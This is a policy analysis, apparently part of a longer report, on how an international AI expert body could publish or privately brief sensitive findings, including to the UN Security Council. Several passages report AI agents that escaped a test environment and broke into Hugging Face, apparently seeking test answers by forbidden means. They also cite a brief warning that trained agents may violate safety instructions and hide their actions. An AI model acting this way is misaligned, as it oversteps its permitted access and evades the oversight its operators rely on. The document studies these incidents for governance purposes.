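| Delangue, Hugging Face | His company's own records of the attack | The attack itself, disclosed in July | Standards for disclosing incidents; mandatory sharing of full agent traces; more open-source AI |

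The insiders disclosed very little. Nobody could check Altman's account of a slowdown, because in the reported remarks he did not name the model, the date or the concern. Amodei's remark about code was largely not new, because Bengio had told reporters in July that AI was writing the vast majority of the code for new versions. Amodei also said that the trend needed to continue for only a year or two, perhaps less, to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in data centres. He may have based that forecast on unreleased models, but listeners could not verify it.

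Altman asked the Council for accurate and rapid incident reporting, but he is not reported to have mentioned the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for weeks. Australia's prime minister was telling reporters about the breach elsewhere in New York while the Council was meeting, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An expert body with access to OpenAI's incident log could have told the Council about the breach, if its contract allowed it to.

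Delangue gave the most useful evidence. He said that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This was awkward for OpenAI and the US government, and a committee that included the United States might well have kept it confidential. He mainly asked for full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent read, wrote and ran. These would let outsiders check a company's account of an incident, though someone would first have to remove passwords and working attacks. At ten seconds per action, reading the 17,600 actions of the July breach would take about 49 hours.

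The obvious criticism of the session is that three of the four briefers ran AI companies. Altman and Amodei asked for common standards, which large companies can usually meet more easily than small ones. Delangue's company hosts open models, and he asked for more of them. Bengio had no company to promote, but he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI that is safe by design, and he asked for international agreements to promote such designs. The Council badly needed to hear from an outside tester who had examined the companies' unreleased models, and none of the four was one.

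The companies' interests don't make their warnings false. Hindustan Times reports a suspicion that the companies want rules that would shield them from liability, and Bengio acknowledged that many people consider the warnings a marketing stunt. He answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. His answer is convincing about the July breach, because Hugging Face had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models, but it doesn't address forecasts like Amodei's.

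Bengio and Amodei also disagreed in public about the race between the companies. Bengio said the companies had chosen it: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but said managing the risks was too big a task for any one company, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Both could be right, since one company can delay its own model without stopping its rivals. Expert inspectors could check whether a company that promised to slow down had done so.

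Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the technology leaders that they could not be left to prevent disasters alone. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules within the UN, but the United States rejected a global regulatory scheme. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that international talks should be between governments and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would let any one government block an expert body.

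RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the session produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. The incident channel that came out of that week's summit between Washington and Beijing resembles the notification system Amodei had asked for. But Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* shows that the two governments had been discussing such a system before the summit.

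### Written assessments and their authors

A written assessment can be no better than the evidence its writers could see, and its findings may change if others can edit it. The main models for an expert body differ more in who can edit the assessment than in what evidence its writers can see.

| Assessment | Non-public evidence | Who could change the text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | None in the interim edition; mostly published research since | The chair, after comments from government nominees | About a year |
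| UN AI Panel's report and briefs | No right to any | The 40 members | About six weeks for the first report |
| IPCC | Little; mainly peer-reviewed research | Governments, for the summary; scientists, for the longer report | Five to seven years |

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) explains that the British government set the procedure alone and gave Bengio, the chair, full editorial control. The interim edition of May 2024 used only published sources and had no way to take in classified or company data.

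According to the British government's member list for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, China nominated Zeng Yi, who had spoken at the Council in 2023, while the United States nominated a Commerce Department lawyer and Japan the chief technology officer of Sony Group. These advisers comment on the content for the chair and promote the findings at home. They can't block the text, but they can object in public, as Ireland's representative did in 2024, complaining that the tone was "excessively negative".

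The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), runs to 220 pages and draws on about 100 experts. Its secretariat was at the UK AI Security Institute, and the report credits a researcher from Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, so some of the people involved may have known more than they could write. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that researchers were now finding evidence for them.

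The UN AI Panel wrote its first report in about a month and a half and published it on 1 July 2026, with figures up to May. Guterres said every government would receive it that morning. The panel's 40 members had to agree on the text, and Maria Ressa, the co-chair, called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a United Nations transcript of the launch. Needing everyone's agreement can keep alarming sentences out. As a rough illustration, if each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting such a sentence, all 40 would accept it only about 13% of the time. In practice members negotiate, so more of these sentences would survive, but in weaker form.

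Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the findings were now "independently verified", according to the United Nations. This was an overstatement, because the members had only compared published research. Ressa told reporters that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else sees only what the developers choose to share. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary of the report, adds that developers also carry out many of the safety assessments themselves.

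The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence may not recommend policy. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" the evidence. An AFP reporter objected that decades of describing climate science had not been enough. Bengio replied that the UN had given the job of finding policy agreement to a separate dialogue among governments, and that scientists remained free to speak for themselves.

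Less than three months later, he appeared before the Security Council as co-chair of the panel and called for licensing of frontier AI, which the panel could not have recommended. His audience could easily have taken this for the panel's view. An expert body could avoid this confusion by having its witnesses present only agreed findings and leaving policy advice to people who don't represent it.

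### The panel's two briefs

The panel publishes thematic briefs between reports, which lets it respond to events faster. The first came out in the week of the Council session, about two months after the Hugging Face breach. It defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Under this definition, control can be lost even if an agent does not escape permanently. The panel noted that someone eventually stopped the July attack, but said this did not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents.

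According to Bengio, people can lose control of an AI system if its goal differs from what they intended, it is skilled enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it from doing so. He said all three conditions had been met that summer. The published records support the last two, since the agents had the skill to break in and the test environment failed to contain them. The first is harder to establish because the agents were apparently looking for answers to a test OpenAI had given them, so they may have been pursuing the assigned goal by forbidden means.

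The brief goes further and warns that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do. This may well be true, and Bengio stressed that the agents' behaviour in July was not an isolated case. But the panel would have needed the training records of an unreleased model to show that training caused that behaviour. An expert body with access to the model could have compared its earlier versions and looked for the point in training when the behaviour first appeared.

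The second brief, published on 22 November, needed no such access. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advised that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrow ones of their own, because frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity. Outsiders can check this advice fairly easily by trying it. It may also be more useful to many governments than a finding about a model they will never run.

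### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC gives governments much more say over the text. Appointed scientists write a long report, and representatives of 195 member states then approve its summary for policymakers line by line. If each government had a 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, all 195 would accept it only about 14% of the time, so almost every important sentence is open to bargaining. Pouget and colleagues note that critics accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach compromise.

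A government that has approved a report line by line can't easily dismiss its findings later as foreign propaganda, which would be valuable if a finding concerned an American or Chinese model. But line-by-line approval would work badly in the software-flaw case, because all the governments would have to see the evidence to argue about it, and the model would be obsolete before they finished.

### Carnegie's case for two reports

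Pouget and colleagues, who published their paper with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, concluded in August 2024 that no single process could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. A report that involves all governments has to cover the topics they care about, including economic benefits, and this makes it slow. A small group of scientists can write quickly about dangerous models, but governments that took no part may ignore the result. The paper therefore recommends two reports:

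- The UN would run a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits over several years, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC.
- Independent scientists would publish at least one report a year on the risks of advanced AI. A permanent host outside the UN would support them, and governments would have little say beyond endorsing the questions.

The UN could formally ask for the scientists' report and use it in its own work. But the scientists could publish without waiting for the UN, and their findings would not have to match the UN's. Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts. They rated the network of national AI institutes weak on global inclusion. They rated the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only mixed on independence. The International Science Council was more inclusive, but its project-based funding was less reliable.

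The UN instead chose a panel led by scientists, and governments don't approve its text. This is closer to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose drafts governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues thought that model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. They also feared that a scientist-led UN process would dilute the content on AI risks. That has not obviously happened, since the panel put frontier AI first in its July report. They also worried that such a process would lack the political weight of a text governments had negotiated, and this concern still looks reasonable.

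Bengio chairs one of the two existing international reports and co-chairs the other. This helps each team know what the other is doing, but it also gives a government that distrusts him a reason to discount both. The reports therefore provide less of an independent check than reports from two separately led teams would.

Neither report solves the problem of company data. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect it from developers and "filter, aggregate, and anonymize" sensitive parts before publication. National AI institutes seemed well placed for this, though an institute that also regulates companies might get less data from them. An expert body with access to models could do the same job and also check whether the data was accurate.

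### Publishing in two versions

An expert body would often have evidence that it could not publish. It could then write a public summary and put the evidence itself in a restricted annex for a closed audience, such as a committee or the Security Council in private session. The summary would give the experts' conclusions, how sure they were, and what kinds of evidence they had left out.

The Paris Call plans a public register of "non-sensitive" findings but does not specify who decides which findings qualify. If the developer decides, it could classify anything embarrassing as a trade secret. It would be better for the developer to propose deletions and the experts to rule on them, with the summary listing every refusal to publish by category.

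The two versions can also differ in ways that mislead readers. In October 2002 the US government released a public version of its secret assessment of Iraq's weapons. It left out many of the secret version's qualifications and did not name the agencies that disagreed. Readers thought US intelligence agencies were more certain than they were, and in 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the omissions. An expert body could require both versions to give the same confidence levels and the same number of dissents, and have the dissenters confirm that the public version matched the secret one.

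Readers also need to know that nobody rewrote the annex later, so the experts can publish its hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so anyone who later receives the annex can check that it is the original. The hash doesn't reveal the contents unless the file is easy to guess. If the annex contained only the name of one of 1,000 programs, an attacker could hash all 1,000 names and find the match. The experts can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

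In the software-flaw case, two-version publishing could work as follows.

1. On the day they finish, the experts send the flaws to the software makers and publish only the hash. The restricted annex contains the attacks, prompts, tools, transcripts and the developer's full reply.
2. After 90 days, or sooner if the makers have fixed the flaws, the experts publish the summary. Suppose the model produced a working attack in 12 of 60 attempts with all the experts' tools, and in 3 of 60 without the ones the developer objects to.
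3. Once most users have installed the fixes, the experts release the details of the flaws, so that outsiders can try to repeat the attacks on old copies of the software. They keep the prompts restricted for longer, because these might help someone find new flaws.

Readers of the summary could then judge the dispute fairly well. The developer was right that the tools made a large difference, but the model could also succeed without them. The 95% interval for 3 successes in 60 is about 1% to 14%, so readers could see that the experts' estimate was rough.

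For up to 90 days, however, most governments would know only that the experts had published a hash. If criminals began to exploit the flaws during that time, the experts should publish a warning at once, even without fixes. They might also publish early if the developer released the model before the 90 days were over, since its customers would then have the same ability. A developer could use that rule to pressure the experts, but only by releasing a dangerous model, and the summary could give the date the experts warned the developer.

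## Closed briefings to the UN Security Council

Experts who don't want to publish a finding could ask the 15 members of the Security Council to hear it in private. The United States and China have permanent seats there, so the main host states would hear the briefing at the same time. The other 178 UN members would not hear it.

The experts cannot call a Council meeting. Any Council member can request one under the Council's provisional rules of procedure, and the UN Charter lets any other state (Article 35) or the Secretary-General (Article 99) bring a dangerous situation to the Council. An expert body would therefore need at least one government or the Secretary-General to raise its concerns there.

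### What each format keeps secret

Council members can hear a briefing in private in four ways.

| Format | Who may attend | Can outside experts brief? | Record | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | The 15 members, plus states and people the Council invites | Yes | A full transcript, which the UN Secretariat keeps confidential | That the meeting took place, and under which agenda item |
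| Closed consultations | The 15 members and UN officials | Not usually | No transcript | Points for the press that all members accept |
| Informal interactive dialogue | The 15 members and invited guests | Yes | No transcript | Possibly nothing |
| Closed Arria-formula meeting | Members who choose to come, and the convenor's guests | Yes | No Council record | Whatever participants decide to say |

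The rules of procedure cover only the first format in any detail. Rule 48 makes Council meetings public unless the Council decides otherwise. Rule 37 lets the Council invite other states, and rule 39 lets it invite UN officials or anyone else it considers competent, which would include AI experts. Rule 55 requires a communiqué after each private meeting, which usually reveals little beyond who attended.

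According to *Formal private meeting with OPCW Director-General taps underused Security Council format* (Sievers and Daws, 2019), rule 56 lets states that took part in a private meeting consult the transcript at any time, but the Council usually counts only those that spoke as having taken part. States that only watched need permission. The United Nations reports that the Council has later published several such transcripts, so what experts say in a private meeting may eventually become public.

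In closed consultations, briefers normally have to come from within the UN system, and the state under discussion does not attend. For years the rule on briefers kept the head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, out of the monthly consultations on Syria, because the OPCW is independent of the UN. A UN disarmament official usually briefed members instead. An AI expert body outside the UN could likewise have to rely on an official who had not done the tests to brief the Council. However, the head of the IAEA, which is also independent, did brief consultations on Iraq in 2002.

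In November 2019 Britain moved the Syria briefing to a private meeting, where the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could speak and Syria could reply. The British ambassador expected that some members would be "playing to the gallery" in the open chamber. States outside the Council could ask to watch the private meeting, which they cannot do for consultations or interactive dialogues.

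An interactive dialogue is the most discreet of the three formats that the Council's president chairs. The UN announces private meetings in its daily journal, but not these dialogues. However, there is no transcript, so members who later disagree about what an expert said cannot check.

Arria-formula meetings are named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who started them in 1992 over the war in Bosnia. One or more Council members invite the others, and some have stayed away, according to a note by the UN Secretariat. The meetings are not an activity of the Council. A UN background note described them as "very informal, confidential gatherings", but Sievers and Daws show that some have become webcast events with prepared speeches. A convenor who wanted secrecy today would have to ask for it.

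The *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), a guide to the Council's working methods, encourages briefers to keep their opening remarks to 15 minutes in meetings and 10 in consultations. It also encourages the president to brief other states informally soon after consultations. The president's press lines need consensus, so one member can keep a finding out of them.

### Nine votes for a briefing, a veto over a decision

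Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine of the Security Council's 15 votes for any decision. Any permanent member can veto a substantive proposal by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Permanent members have no veto on procedural questions.

Adding a subject to the agenda and inviting a speaker are procedural decisions, which permanent members cannot veto. In December 2014 China and Russia voted against discussing human rights in North Korea, but 11 members voted in favour and the meeting went ahead. The Council can also refuse to hear an expert. In October 2020 Russia wanted it to hear José Bustani, a former head of the OPCW, on Syria, but three members voted in favour, six voted against and six abstained. Russia's ambassador then read Bustani's statement aloud.

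| What the experts want | Votes needed | Can the United States or China stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| To speak at a private meeting | Nine | No |
| A Council statement, or agreed press lines | Consensus | Yes, and so can any elected member |
| A resolution, for example one ordering an inspection | Nine, with no permanent member against | Yes |

A briefing is much easier to get than a decision, since seven members would have to withhold their votes to prevent it. However, members vote only in formal meetings, so nine of them can insist on a private meeting but not on an informal dialogue. In theory, a permanent member could claim that the invitation was a substantive question and veto it, but none has used this "double veto" for decades.

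The expert body should not depend on the Council for its existence. Russia's veto ended the North Korea panel in 2024. Latvia's ambassador, Pavļuta-Deslandes (2026), said in *Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, PR of Latvia to the United Nations* that the sanctions committee the panel had served still could not function properly. If the expert body had its own mandate and funding, its experts could brief the Council by invitation, and a veto could not shut the body down.

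### Iraq: one set of reports, two conclusions

In November 2002 the Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. UNMOVIC, the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, inspected for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA looked for a nuclear programme. Both reported directly to the Council.

Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December. It contained details that could have helped other countries build weapons, so the five permanent members received the full text and the ten elected members received an edited one. Syria, then an elected member, objected. The division made some sense because the five already had nuclear weapons and would learn little from the removed passages. Dividing access this way would make no sense for working software attacks, because the permanent members could use them at least as well as anyone else.

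Hans Blix of UNMOVIC and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA first briefed members in closed consultations on 19 December and 9 January. After the second briefing, Blix told reporters that inspectors had found no "smoking gun", so the main finding was public within hours. From 27 January they also reported in open meetings. On 14 February Blix said his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found no banned weapons except a small number of empty chemical munitions. But Iraq had not accounted for many weapons it had once had. For example, it had not proved its claim that it destroyed its 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991.

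Both sides used these reports. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed and had failed to do so. France, Russia and Germany argued that inspections were working and should continue. Blix said on 7 March that the remaining work would take months, not weeks or years. Ten days later the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a second resolution. They had never secured nine votes for it, and France had promised to veto it. The invasion began on 20 March.

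The members mostly disagreed about who had to prove what and how long to wait, and more secrecy would not have settled either point. Closed sessions did let members question the inspectors more freely, and could protect tips about sites not yet inspected. But the most useful correction was made publicly, and concerned a claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA had asked for the documents behind the claim, and the United States handed them over in February. The agency's experts soon recognised them as forgeries, and ElBaradei said so in the open meeting of 7 March. If he had said so only in a closed session, governments that relied on the claim would have found it easier to keep repeating it.

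An AI expert body would face the same dispute over the burden of proof. If a developer could not show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, some governments would see this as grounds for action, while others would ask for more tests. The Council could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand how to respond to each finding, though its members rarely make such commitments.

### Iran: a board between the inspectors and the Council

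The inspectors in Iran reported first to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and meets in private. An Iranian opposition group had revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002. From June 2003 the Board considered confidential reports on the inspectors' findings. It declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in September 2005, with Russia and China abstaining. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. This time Russia and China voted in favour, on the understanding that the Council would take no action before March.

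The Board's confidentiality was weak, because journalists often obtained the reports on the day members received them. Confidentiality worked better for the underlying evidence. Inspectors had found traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment, which suggested that Iran might be making it. Iran said the traces had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. Pakistan, where the parts came from, sent components to Vienna for comparison, which it would hardly have done if the examination had been public. In 2005 the agency concluded that the results mostly supported Iran's explanation.

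Secrecy also made it harder for Iran to answer the accusations. The United States showed the agency documents that apparently described weapons research, but the agency did not always have copies it could give Iran. Iran called the material fabricated. A developer or host state could fairly complain if experts accused it based on evidence it could not examine.

In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, with only Qatar voting against. In December it imposed sanctions unanimously. Three years of shared technical reports probably made it easier for rivals to vote together, though Russia and China first got the sanctions weakened. Iran kept enriching. It also responded to the referral by ending the wider inspections it had voluntarily allowed since 2003, so the International Atomic Energy Agency knew less about Iran's programme than it had before the referral.

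An AI expert body could have a committee of interested states do the job of the IAEA's Board, resolving technical disputes and referring only the most serious cases to the Council. This step would add delay, and the 32 months the IAEA took between first report and referral would be far too long for an AI model. The IAEA's statute requires its Board to report breaches to the Council, but no treaty gives an AI committee that duty, so each referral would be a political choice.

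### Authority, speed and a common hearing

The Council can use its binding powers to make general rules, as it did in 2004 when resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Morocco suggested a similar approach for AI capabilities in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Such a resolution could require governments to protect model weights or report serious incidents. Either the United States or China could veto it, and both are more likely to allow a rule about terrorists than one about their own companies.

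The Council can also meet quickly. After pagers and other devices exploded across Lebanon on 17 and 18 September 2024, it met on the 20th. A year later it met two days after Russian drones reportedly entered Polish airspace. Neither meeting settled anything, but a quick warning about a software flaw would be useful even if the Council did nothing more.

The best argument for this channel may be that rivals hear the evidence together. In a private meeting, the Chinese ambassador could question the experts in front of the American ambassador, which could not happen on the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. They might still disagree, as members did over Iraq, but it would be harder for either to misrepresent the finding.

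### Leaks, thin expertise and bargaining

With the invented 2% yearly risk of a leak per government, the chance that at least one of the 15 members leaks a secret within a year is about 26%, lower than for the committee of twenty. But this calculation doesn't cover what members might do with a secret they keep. The five permanent members all have intelligence services that break into foreign computers, and a working attack would interest all five. Members also spy on each other. In January 2003, the US National Security Agency asked its British counterpart to help eavesdrop on undecided Council members before the Iraq vote. A British translator, Katharine Gun, leaked the request.

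The experts could respond by giving the UN Security Council an assessment that leaves out the attacks. They could not easily share the evidence with only a few trusted members, because the Council accepts the principle that all its members should have full access to documents on a matter it is actively considering.

Few diplomats could judge the evidence presented in a closed briefing. Security Council Report found that members have no consolidated analysis of how new technologies affect peace and security. It recommended an informal expert group, which members can form without a resolution or the consent of every member. Greece and Latvia have since announced one with eight other members, according to El Balad. Those ten states are also one more than the nine needed to invite an outside expert. The arrangement may not last, since five elected members leave at the end of each year and Greece's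 term ends this December.

An expert group of diplomats could prepare questions and explain the answers to ambassadors, but it could not rerun a test. Council members without a national AI institute would still have to trust either the experts or an ally, which would have its own interests.

Bargaining is harder to avoid when the Council issues a joint statement. In October 2024 it adopted its only statement devoted to science and technology. According to Security Council Report, the negotiations removed early references to expert advice and partnerships with scientists, a request that the Secretary-General reflect scientific advances in his reports, and a promise to "anticipate" developments. The experts can protect their finding by finalizing the text before the meeting and publishing its hash. Members could then argue about how to respond without rewriting the finding.

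### Does AI belong in the Council?

Some governments doubt that the Council should deal with AI at all. Russia has questioned how such a broad theme fits the Council's mandate, and prefers forums where every state takes part. It was also the only Council member to vote against a resolution on military AI that a General Assembly committee approved by 165 votes to 2 in October 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Brazil has warned against treating AI too much as a security matter.

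The UN Charter gives the Council fairly broad discretion over what it takes up. Article 34 lets it investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, and Article 39 lets it decide what counts as a threat to the peace. The Council declared the 2014 Ebola outbreak such a threat, so it could plausibly do the same for a model that could disable hospitals in several countries. At the open meeting in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that misuse and loss of control were serious enough for the Council to address, according to dpa-AFX.

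Supporters have mostly avoided claiming a power to regulate AI. In December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised only to keep following what AI means for the Council's work. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, thinks this vagueness lets members monitor the risks without fighting over jurisdiction. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reports that Latvia's ambassador said before her country's presidency in November 2026 that global rules for AI were the General Assembly's job.

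A briefing on one dangerous model fits this narrower role. Brazil accepts that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI. Russia took part in the 2024 meeting on Lebanon and recommended a UN directory of contacts for computer incidents. Russia would probably object less to a report on one American model than to another debate on AI in general, although it might object again if the model were Russian.

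An expert body that reported only to the Council would also have no audience for findings on AI's effects on jobs and inequality. According to a commentary in IPS Journal, the September 2026 session ignored these effects because the Council deals only with peace and security.

### Closed sessions on technology so far

No closed Council briefing on frontier AI is publicly documented, although an unannounced dialogue could have escaped notice. The formal meetings on AI from 2023 to 2026 were all open. Members also held Arria-formula meetings on AI in December 2023 and April 2025, and the United Nations appears to have published a transcript of the second. Latvia planned the first session of the new informal expert group for November 2026, but such groups consist of members' own specialists, and their sessions are not Council meetings. The US government briefed Britain on the cryptographic weaknesses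 of December 2026, but no public report mentions a briefing to the Council.

The nearest precedents concern drones and hacking. In July 2019 Peru arranged an informal interactive dialogue on armed drones. In March 2020 members discussed a large cyberattack on Georgia that had hit government bodies, courts and broadcasters the previous October. According to Security Council Report, some members had considered an open briefing, but the Council settled for closed consultations under "any other business". Under the Council's usual practice, Georgia could not attend. Immediately afterwards, Estonia, Britain and the United States blamed Russian military intelligence in statements to the press. Russia replied that nobody had shown any evidence, and the Council produced no outcome.

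The three governments used the closed session mainly to draw attention to an accusation they wanted to make anyway. An expert briefing might have been more useful to the other members, who had to choose between the accusers' intelligence and Russia's denial.

### The software-flaw case in the Council

The experts should approach the Council only after they have told the software makers about the flaws and finished their tests. An earlier request for a meeting would alert the US government while it could still cut off their access.

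Latvia, for example, asks for an informal interactive dialogue. The experts favour this format because it avoids an announcement that would prompt attackers to start looking for flaws. The United States objects, so Latvia proposes a private meeting and gets nine votes. The agenda lists the meeting only as "maintenance of international peace and security", the Council's usual heading for broad topics.

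The experts use their 15 minutes to report how often the model succeeded with and without the disputed tools. They also present the developer's objection, name the kinds of systems most at risk and recommend protective steps, but nobody demonstrates an attack. The Council could invite the developer under rule 39 to make its own case.

China asks for the evidence. The experts offer all 15 Council members the same supervised visit to a secure room. This gives every member equal access, but skilled visitors would still learn a good deal. The experts could limit the visit to a demonstration on sealed computers. The United States says the developer is already adding safeguards and the Council does not need to act.

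The United States would then veto a resolution asking the developer to delay the release. Members might still agree on a short statement urging all states to install updates quickly, since this would blame nobody. If they could not agree even on that, each government could act on what it had heard, and any of them could speak to reporters, so the experts would need a public summary ready.

The 178 UN members outside the Security Council need the protective advice too. The experts could ask the UN to send it on the day of the meeting through its directory of contacts for computer incidents, which covered 121 states in January 2026. The roughly 70 states without a contact would have to learn of the advice from a neighbour or the news. The experts should write the advice assuming it will leak.
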